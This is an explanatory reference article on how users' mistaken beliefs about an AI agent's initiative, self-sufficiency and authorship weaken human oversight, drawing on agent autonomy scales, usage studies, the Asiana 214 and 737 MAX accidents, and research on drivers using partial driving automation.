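# How mistaken beliefs about an AI agent's autonomy affect human oversight

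## What it means to misjudge an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. An agent told to fix a failing test, for example, might read the files, edit one, run the test and edit again. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent more broadly as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, a definition it can apply to usage data.

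Agents are appealing because users don't have to spell out every step in advance. For the same reason, users need some idea of what an agent will do alone and what it will check with them first. A user who thinks the agent will ask before deleting anything may leave it unattended. Users often overestimate or underestimate an agent's autonomy, as pilots and drivers did with earlier machines.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, treats autonomy as how far a system can select and carry out actions with limited human intervention. Autonomy in this sense depends on how the system is engineered and deployed, not on whether it is conscious.

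Oversight of an agent consists of monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and deciding when to defer to it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly describe oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The definition here includes deferring because an agent saves a person very little effort if they check its every step. Anthropic likewise says that good oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that someone using an agent usually has to get their own work done while guarding against mistakes by the system that is doing it.

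### Initiative, self-sufficiency and authorship

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a response to a US Defense Science Board report on military autonomy, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call it a myth that autonomy is a single quantity. They distinguish two everyday senses of the word: self-sufficiency, the ability of a thing to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than NASA let them use. NASA worried about the consequences of a mistake and had a large team of engineers micromanage the rovers, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle.

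Users mostly experience an AI agent's self-directedness as initiative, the part of autonomy that involves acting without asking first. A user who tells an email agent to answer the landlord, expecting a draft, has underestimated its initiative if the agent sends the reply. Another user overestimates a calendar agent's initiative by leaving it to sort out two clashing appointments. An hour before the first, the user finds that both still stand because the agent had asked a question in a tab that nobody opened.

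Self-sufficiency is the part of autonomy that concerns whether an agent can work safely without a human to watch, correct or rescue it. A user overestimates it when they let a shopping agent order the week's groceries without checking the order, and the agent buys far too many lemons. A user who watches every click while an agent renames holiday photographs, a job it does without trouble, underestimates its self-sufficiency and saves no effort by using it.

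People made both mistakes about self-sufficiency before AI agents existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the other example, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

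Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation, which makes it easy to misjudge after a run of good experience. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that looks autonomous at home but would fail outdoors in Antarctica, though nothing inside it has changed. A user's belief about an agent can become wrong in the same way, when the tenth task differs from the first nine in a way that did not seem important.

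A user can judge an agent's initiative and self-sufficiency correctly and still misjudge its authorship, the part of autonomy that concerns who actually makes a choice, regardless of who approves it. For example, a manager asks an agent to find a hotel near a conference. The agent rules out forty hotels, offers one and asks whether to book it. The manager clicks yes and later tells colleagues that she picked the hotel, although she never saw the other forty. She underestimated the agent's authorship. A man overestimates it if he marvels that his agent thought to send his mother flowers every May, when he himself set the date, shop and price two years ago.

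A single episode can include both programmed behavior and behavior the agent chose. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that act unprompted, describes a user who had scheduled a wake-up for her companion. Once, after waking, it researched a school she had previously mentioned. She told the researchers that the waking was programmed but that what the companion did next was its own decision. Many such companions work this way, with code prompting the model to act and the model selecting the action. "Decision" may not be the right word for what a model does, but she was still right to attribute the selection to the companion, since no human had chosen the school.

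### Granted and actual autonomy

Granted autonomy is what the settings and instructions allow the agent to do without asking. Actual autonomy is how many consequential choices the agent makes without a human considering them. Suppose two programmers use the same coding agent. The first must approve each command in a permission prompt before it runs, and she approves forty in an afternoon without reading any. The second has turned the prompts off but reads along as the agent works and stops it twice when it takes a bad approach. The first programmer's agent has more actual autonomy, even though she granted it less, because she doesn't consider any of the choices she approves.

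Anthropic found a pattern like the second programmer's in records of Claude Code, its coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its stop), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

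That is a plausible reading, though the interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they look. When Anthropic had its model sort the reasons people interrupted, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, so some interruptions came from impatience. The count also doesn't show whether users were paying attention during the nine in ten turns they didn't interrupt. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex.

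An agent may also use less autonomy than it has been granted. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on minimal ones. Stopping to ask lowers the agent's actual autonomy if the user thinks about the answer.

Sometimes users misunderstand how much autonomy they have granted an agent. The book *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an approval queue that its author built to hold back decisions the agent had no permission to make. The queue looked conservative, but some of the scripts let actions through when a required component was missing, so commands ran without the validation the queue was meant to enforce. The book concludes that a gate that cannot change what happens only records assent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners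 and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may technically do from what the user intended. An agent may have access to a whole disk when the user meant it to use only one folder.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that differences between developers explained much more of the variation in the autonomy they gave agents than the type of activity did. Respondents rated that autonomy from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work) across 11 activities. For testing, 53% gave a 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. But 12% kept testing under close supervision, and 13% let the agent plan independently. These ratings are the developers' own reports, so they don't show how much autonomy the agents actually had.

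### Five levels with a role for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most convenient scale for describing how much autonomy an agent is granted. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | The user is | The agent | The user's means of control |
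|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | an operator | helps on request and leaves the long-term plan to the user | full control of the workflow |
| L2 | a collaborator | plans and works alongside the user | editing the agent's work, or taking it over at any point |
| L3 | a consultant | leads the planning and the work, and asks for preferences and expertise | comments, requests for changes, a pause |
| L4 | an approver | turns to the user only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | yes or no, and conditions set beforehand |
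| L5 | an observer | plans and does everything | activity logs and an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues run the same request, for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, at all five levels, with the same model and tools each time. At L1 the user does the searching while the agent suggests queries and summarises. At L2 the agent hits a paywalled article and tells the user, who decides that it can skip the article. At L4 the agent asks for login details if a site requires them and otherwise ignores articles it cannot open. The choice to leave a source out of the report is then the agent's, and the user may never learn that it was made.

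The last step at L4 shows authorship even more clearly. The agent has already decided on a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Both agents consult the user, but at L4 the user starts from the agent's answer.

Because the levels are defined by an agent's design, they describe granted autonomy. Feng and colleagues list preventing "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at L4. If a user approves everything unread, an L4 agent is in practice an L5 agent. They come close to saying this when they judge that an L5 agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also propose certificates that state an agent's highest permitted level, but these would certify the agent's design without showing how attentive its user is.

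A level is separate from capability too. A very able agent can operate at L1 if its developers have it wait for the user, and a mediocre one can operate at L5 on a small enough job. Other scales mix the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that runs from a system able to do a single automated task to one that does all tasks without oversight. It also includes a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, which ties higher autonomy to progress in general capability. The consultant in the Morris scale is the AI, which takes a substantive part only when a human calls on it, whereas the consultant in the Feng scale is the user, and the agent is in charge of the work. A buyer who is told that an agent is at Feng's "consultant level" but has the Morris scale in mind will expect the agent to wait until called on.

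The Feng scale is nonetheless being adopted. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents by risk, uses the scale and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

Bradshaw and colleagues had objected to the idea of levels twelve years earlier. They argued that a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness at the same time, and that a mission consists of many functions, each of which may divide the work between human and machine differently. The objection applies fairly well to AI agents. One coding agent may read files like an L5 system, install packages like an L4 system and wait for orders before it publishes anything. The scale still works for a single function in a single setup, but it can mislead users who take a level as a description of the whole agent.

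### What the overseer has in mind, and what attention does

A mental model is a user's understanding of what a system can do, will do and will leave to the user. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners base their mental models largely on the agent's output, the changes it made, its logs and the reasoning it displays. They understand less clearly the agent's decisions, its use of data and its other activity behind the scenes. This gap is a problem because anything an agent does without asking is likely to fall within it.

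Calibration is the match between what a user believes about a system and how the system behaves. Lee and See use the word more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from the beliefs that feed it. Trust then feeds an intention to rely on the machine, which leads to actual reliance unless something such as workload or lack of time prevents it. Because autonomy has three parts, a user can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another.

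Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually worked. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both, many of which used simulated cockpits. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system failed to flag and to follow the system when it is wrong, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

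Rubber-stamping is approving a system's output without evaluating it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a common cause with agents, approval fatigue, in which users face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue and habit can lead users to rubber-stamp even when they know how autonomous the agent is, so mistaken beliefs about autonomy do not explain every case.

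### When a user looks

A small model makes it easier to see what a false belief does to monitoring. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. A user looks at what the agent is doing when

a × h × d × L > c

Here *a* is the user's estimate of the chance that the agent will act without asking, and *h* is the user's estimate of the chance that the act is harmful. *d* is the chance that looking would catch the harm in time, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the time looking takes. Suppose a wrongly deleted folder takes ten hours to rebuild, so *L* is 600 minutes. Suppose also that looking takes 2 minutes and catches half of all harmful acts, so *c* is 2 minutes and *d* is 0.5.

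| What the user believes | a | h | Looking is worth | Does the user look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, in this example | 0.4 | 0.05 | 6 minutes | yes |
| The agent always asks first | 0 | 0.05 | 0 minutes | no |
| The agent hardly ever does harm | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.6 minutes | no |
| The agent never asks | 1 | 0.05 | 15 minutes | yes, and watches more |

The first user gets 6 minutes of expected benefit from a check that takes 2 minutes. The user who believes the agent always asks doesn't check, which is sensible given that belief. The same is true of the user who puts the chance of harm at one in two hundred. With the other values fixed, anyone who puts *a* below about 0.13 stops checking, as does anyone who puts *h* below about 0.017. The user who thinks the agent never asks makes the opposite mistake. He values a check at 15 minutes, so one that takes 10 minutes seems worthwhile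 to him, but the expected benefit is only 6.

The model counts only acts the agent takes without asking for approval, so it assumes that the user checks each request before approving it. If she approves requests without checking them, even a correct belief that the agent always asks gives no protection. The model also has no separate term for who made a choice. A user who mistakes the agent's choice for her own sees nothing of the agent's to check, which is equivalent to setting *a* to zero for that choice.

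*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a more serious model of this kind. It weighs the time a user spends confirming an agent's steps against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo everything after it, and computes when the agent should stop for a check. In an experiment with 48 participants, checks at the computed points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This model chooses when the user checks, whereas the model above concerns a user who must decide alone, based only on a belief. In a small study before the experiment, six of eight participants reported that they were still unsure when to check even when they could take control of an agent.

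An older model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best pattern of looking in that model was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, and participants with constantly reliable automation drifted into patterns with higher penalties. In the model above, by contrast, the best amount of looking falls as *h* falls, so a user is right to look less at a safer agent, and the mistake is to think the agent safer than it is.

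Underestimating an agent's initiative and overestimating its self-sufficiency therefore both lead users not to look at what the agent is doing. In the example, each user gives up 6 minutes of expected benefit to save 2. But the two users need different warnings. The user who believes *a* = 0 expects to see every act before it happens, so learning that the agent's acts are often harmful would still give him no reason to look. If the user who believes *h* = 0.005 learned that the agent never asks, the expected benefit of looking would rise to only 1.5 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it takes. Someone who records only that a user did not look cannot tell which belief was the reason, or whether the user was simply tired.

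## Airline pilots who misjudged what the automation would do by itself

Air accident investigators can often find out why a pilot did not check what the automation was doing. Flight recorders show what the automation did second by second, voice recorders capture what the crew said, and pilots who survive can explain what they expected. In the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, the pilots overestimated how much the system that controls engine power could handle without them. Before the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had told the pilots about a system that could act without their command, so they underestimated what the automation would do by itself.

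### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. An experienced captain who was still training on the 777 was flying, with an instructor beside him and a relief first officer watching from a third seat. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down at the right angle was out of service, so the trainee captain had to judge the descent himself. He had never done this in a 777 outside the simulator and found it stressful, according to *Operational Factors*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's slides on the crash.

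Asiana Airlines Flight 214 was too high on its approach, so the trainee captain selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. The mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude is set on the control panel, and he had already set 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that this put the autothrottle, which moves the levers to control engine power, into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD the levers stay where the pilot leaves them, and nothing controls the speed automatically. The word HOLD appeared on both pilots' displays, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

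Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reprints the NTSB's timeline of what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed was exactly on target, but the engines were idling |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | The speed had dropped below the reference landing speed of 132 |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | At about this point the instructor saw that the speed was low |
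| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounded |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor called "speed" and pushed the levers forward |

The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. In the NTSB's tests, a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) would probably have succeeded if the crew had started it 11 seconds before impact.

The trainee captain told investigators he believed the autothrottle always kept the selected speed while it was on. He thought that if a pilot overrode the levers, it would take over again when the pilot let go. He also expected it to add full power if the speed fell too low, like a protection on the Airbus he used to fly. The 777 did have a similar feature, which "woke up" the autothrottle at low speed, and instructors had demonstrated it to him in the simulator. But the feature worked when the autothrottle was disconnected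 and did not work in HOLD mode, according to the trade publisher Informa Markets. He would therefore have been better protected with the autothrottle off. Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management* puts the threshold at 8 knots below the reference speed. The aircraft slowed past that point roughly 20 seconds before impact.

These beliefs affected where the pilots looked. In *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), NTSB investigator William Bramble says the instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee captain missed it for at least 24. His explanation is that people look where they expect something to change, and the crew thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Cox, who also worked on the investigation, adds that none of the pilots could remember where the levers had been during the last minutes.

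The belief was one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed workload and fatigue for the poor monitoring, and the trainee captain was busy trying to stay on the right descent path. Even after the instructor saw the low speed and thought the autothrottle might not be working, about 12 seconds passed before he pushed the levers forward. Bramble said that each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting a go-around, so the instructor was still relying on his colleague.

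### Mode confusion

*How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) explains how pilots lose track of what cockpit automation is doing. A mode is a state that determines how a system behaves and what a given input does. The classic mode error is to do something that would be right in a different mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. With a simple device, users can avoid the error by remembering what they last selected. But cockpit automation also changes modes without the pilot selecting them, when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears a speed limit, or as a side effect of an input to another system. The pilot may therefore miss a change and fail to step in.

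Asiana 214 fits this account closely. When the trainee captain selected flight level change, the autothrottle stopped controlling speed and began setting power for a climb. When he pulled the thrust levers back, the autothrottle switched to another mode, HOLD. He knew he had moved the levers but didn't know that this had changed the mode.

The autothrottle could have left HOLD in several ways. One was for the aircraft to reach the selected altitude, but it was already below that altitude and descending. Another was for the pilots to switch off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot how to steer. Because the autopilot was already off, this would have made the autothrottle control speed again. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning one back on. On this flight the two were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle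 did not control speed as the crew expected.

The trainee captain's misunderstanding was common. In the interviews that Albright reprints, the NTSB asked four of Asiana's 777 instructor captains what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the levers back in this situation. Two answered correctly, one said that it would go back to controlling speed, and one did not know. It is also unclear whether a warning would have been enough, because a ground instructor told the NTSB that he had taught his students about the exception, including the trainee captain.

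Sarter and Woods had seen similar gaps in a simulator study of 20 airline pilots, *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994). They traced most of the pilots' difficulties to poor awareness of the active mode and incomplete mental models of how the automation worked. Such gaps can last for years because most flights never expose them. For example, a pilot who wrongly believes that the autothrottle always protects him may not find out until he needs the protection.

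### The 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had never heard of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was new on the 737 MAX. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, which meant the pilots were flying by hand. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, states that the crew's manuals and training contained no information about MCAS.

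The flight left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a left-hand sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than the right-hand one. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is a stall warning, and the displays soon showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. The captain asked for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took more than three minutes to find the checklist.

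Ten seconds after he began reading it, the flaps came fully up and MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed the nose up again, using a switch on his control column to move the stabilizer back. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes or so, about one every 15 seconds, and the crew trimmed the nose up after each. When a controller asked whether the aircraft was descending, the first officer replied that they had a flight control problem and were flying manually, and MCAS activated again one second later.

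The captain then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer's trim inputs were too short to cancel what MCAS was doing. Within a minute the stabilizer was close to its nose-down limit, and pulling on the column with around 100 pounds of force did not stop the dive. All 189 people on board died.

Neither pilot survived, so we can only infer what they believed. They were monitoring their instruments, and they asked controllers for the aircraft's altitude and speed to check the readings. They repeatedly countered the nose-down movements but did not stop what was causing them. Two switches in the cockpit would have cut off the stabilizer's electric motor, but the crew never used them. That is consistent with not knowing that a system was moving the stabilizer by itself, though a heavy workload and poor communication would also help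 to explain it.

Another false expectation may have made the diagnosis harder. Earlier 737s displayed a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On the MAX, a software error limited the message to aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT notes that crews would not have known this. A pilot waiting for the message could easily have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

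A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before and landed safely. Their captain noticed that the stabilizer kept moving nose-down after the first officer stopped trimming. He treated this as a runaway stabilizer, a failure that pilots have a procedure for, and used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the movement returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

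He did not know about MCAS either. In his safety report he wrote that the speed trim system, an older function he knew about, was running in the wrong direction. His explanation was wrong, but he had seen that something was moving the stabilizer without a command from the pilots, and that was enough for him to choose the right switches. A third pilot in the cockpit also helped by warning him that the aircraft was diving. But he did not mention the stabilizer problem or the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew could not learn about either from it.

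By the time of the second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, 737 MAX pilots were supposed to have Boeing's instructions for responding to uncommanded stabilizer movement. Regulators had ordered airlines to provide the instructions after the Lion Air crash, although not formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopia's investigators cited a lack of documentation about MCAS. The NTSB called that finding misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

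The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches. According to early findings summarized by KNKT, they then could not trim the aircraft by hand. The NTSB maintained that they could have recovered by using the existing procedures properly, while Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs. Either way, the pilots appear to have recognized that the stabilizer was moving by itself and still could not regain control. Boeing later changed MCAS as well as the manuals and training. Boeing says MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

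### Errors with an automated aid

Accidents cannot show how often people make such mistakes, because investigators study only flights that went wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a controlled comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students perform a simulated flight task in which they kept a marker on target while watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The researchers told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right.

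The aid failed to flag a few events that it should have flagged. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed only 3%. Missing something because the aid did not flag it is called an omission error. On other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 65% of the time. Acting on a wrong prompt is called a commission error.

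The crew of Asiana 214 made something close to an omission error. They had an accurate speed display in front of them, and no alert sounded until 11 seconds before impact. Neither the Asiana accident nor the Lion Air accident contains a clear commission error. The Lion Air crew had a false stall warning for most of the flight but did not respond by pushing the nose down. Professional pilots do make commission errors in simulators, though. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present.

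Skitka and colleagues did not measure what the students believed about the aid's autonomy. But the students had been told how far to trust the aid and where to find the right answer, and many still followed the aid, so a false belief cannot be the whole explanation. Correcting users' beliefs may not be enough to make them check.

### Practice and training

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make its overseers less able to do their job. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people lose manual skills they don't use, and they recall knowledge more slowly when they rarely need it. They also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine work. They must first work out what state the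 system is in, and Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB judged that with more manual flying in the 777, the trainee captain would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. One cue he missed was the control column growing heavier as the aircraft slowed. A pilot who keeps the aircraft in trim feels this change, but the trainee had not trimmed and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB urged Asiana to allow more manual flight, both in training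 and on ordinary flights.

The argument fits Lion Air less well. The captain kept the aircraft under control for several minutes by trimming. The first officer did not, but his training records already showed that he had difficulty handling aircraft, and KNKT did not attribute his difficulty to too much automation.

More training does not necessarily solve the problem. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and teams, which is consistent with three pilots in one cockpit missing the same word on a display. In one experiment they discuss, participants who saw a diagnostic aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, those who had seen it fail were no less likely to follow it. Some participants followed wrong advice even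 after looking at readings that contradicted it.

That may help explain why the ground instructor's warning had so little effect. The trainee captain had seen the low-speed protection work in the simulator, but, according to Cox, the simulator training did not show how HOLD could keep it from working.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Users of AI agents can make the same two mistakes. Someone who thinks an agent checks its own work has a reason not to check it, as the Asiana crew had a reason not to watch the speed. Someone who doesn't know that an agent can act in the background may keep correcting the effects of its actions without looking for the cause, as the Lion Air crew did. A user can also change an agent's behavior by accident, for example by approving a whole category of actions when they meant to approve a single action.

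Airline pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft and pass regular checks, whereas most people can start using an agent with no training. If two of four instructor captains could not predict what an autothrottle would do, untrained users will probably have gaps in their understanding of agents too. But training also gave pilots procedures to follow when something went wrong. The Lion Air captain who landed safely misidentified the cause of the problem, but he had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

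Cockpit automation also has a limited number of modes, which manufacturers can document. The NTSB's summary of the 777's autothrottle lists five modes, with fixed rules for entering and leaving HOLD, so a pilot's belief about HOLD is either right or wrong. An AI agent may have a few fixed permission settings, but within them its actions depend on the wording of the request, the files it reads and the version of the model, so no manual can list everything it might do. MCAS is more like an AI agent in one respect, because pilots had no description of it to learn from, but Boeing could have written one.

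Pilots and users of AI agents also differ in how long they have to correct a mistake. The Asiana crew had 28 seconds between the speed dropping below target and the levers moving forward. Someone using an agent to draft a report can stop it, read what it has done and start again, so a late check may still be useful. A late check is of little use after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file with no backup, and the user may not be at the screen when that happens.

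## Drivers who took driver assistance for self-driving

The Asiana crew had years of training and an instructor in the next seat, but a driver can switch on comparable automation on the way home from the dealership. Many drivers who use it wrongly believe that the car can drive safely without anyone watching.

### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

Partial driving automation steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla's Autopilot combines two such features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE International. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human needed on any road) and is separate from the agent levels described earlier. At Level 2 the driver must monitor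 the road, and the car might not signal when the driver needs to take over. At Level 3 the car monitors its surroundings, and the driver must be ready to take over when the car signals.

*Knowledge gap* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US auto insurers, described the limits of such systems. They did not react to traffic lights or stop signs and had trouble detecting stopped vehicles. Lane centering could stop working where the markings faded, and the sensors could lose track of a car ahead as it went over a hill. The dashboard shows these lapses, but drivers often misread it. Most of the 80 volunteers who watched videos of a Mercedes display could not tell what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of the sensors' range. A short orientation beforehand did not help with that, but it did help people notice when lane centering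 was inactive.

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Tesla says both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). CBT News reports that the company has also said Autopilot does not make a car autonomous. IIHS president David Harkey agreed in 2019 that Tesla's manual was clear about keeping hands on the wheel, but said the message had not reached everybody.

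### What people infer from a name

One possible cause of this confusion was the systems' names. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a national telephone survey of 2,005 drivers that IIHS ran in late 2018. Each driver answered questions about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random, so about 800 drivers answered for each name. Interviewers told drivers each system's name but not its brand or what it did.

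When the system was called Autopilot, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 21% to 33% for the other four names. More respondents also thought it would be safe to read, text or talk on a cellphone with Autopilot than with any other name, and 6% thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the others.

Because IIHS assigned the names at random, the differences must come from the names or from what people already associated with them. Some respondents had surely heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so they may have answered based on its reputation. IIHS also collected only opinions and did not observe how respondents drove.

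IIHS later surveyed regular users of three of these systems, about 200 owners for each. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports how many felt comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road. The table compares their answers with those from the earlier survey.

| System | Thought hands-off driving safe, judging by the name | Regular users comfortable not watching the road | Allowed hands-free driving? |
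|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | 48% | 42% | no |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% | no |
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 27% | 53% | yes, with eyes on the road |

The two questions were different, so the percentages in a row can't be compared directly, but the order of the systems is still informative. Super Cruise had the least suggestive name of the three and the largest share of users willing to stop watching. It was also the only one that let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some owners may have concluded that because they didn't need to steer, they didn't need to look either, even though the car's camera checked whether they were looking.

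IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) offers several explanations besides the systems' names. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. ProPILOT stayed on when the driver steered a little, but Autopilot's lane centering switched off, which gave Autopilot drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while Autopilot owners tended to be younger. People who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to buy one that seems to do so.

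### What a month of driving does

Surveys can't show whether people act on these beliefs. To observe drivers directly, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras for about a month at a time. The researchers recorded the drivers' attention and hand position but did not report what the drivers believed, so any link between their behavior and a belief that the car could drive itself is an inference.

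The first results came from ten people driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), after a month with the system the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

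*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed that group and added two more groups, for 29 drivers in all. It measured the share of highway time that drivers spent on visual-manual activities such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

| Group | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
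| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B did less of this with Pilot Assist on than when they drove unaided, but by the end they did more. One would expect this pattern if they started out cautious and gradually came to believe, after driving without trouble, that the car could manage.

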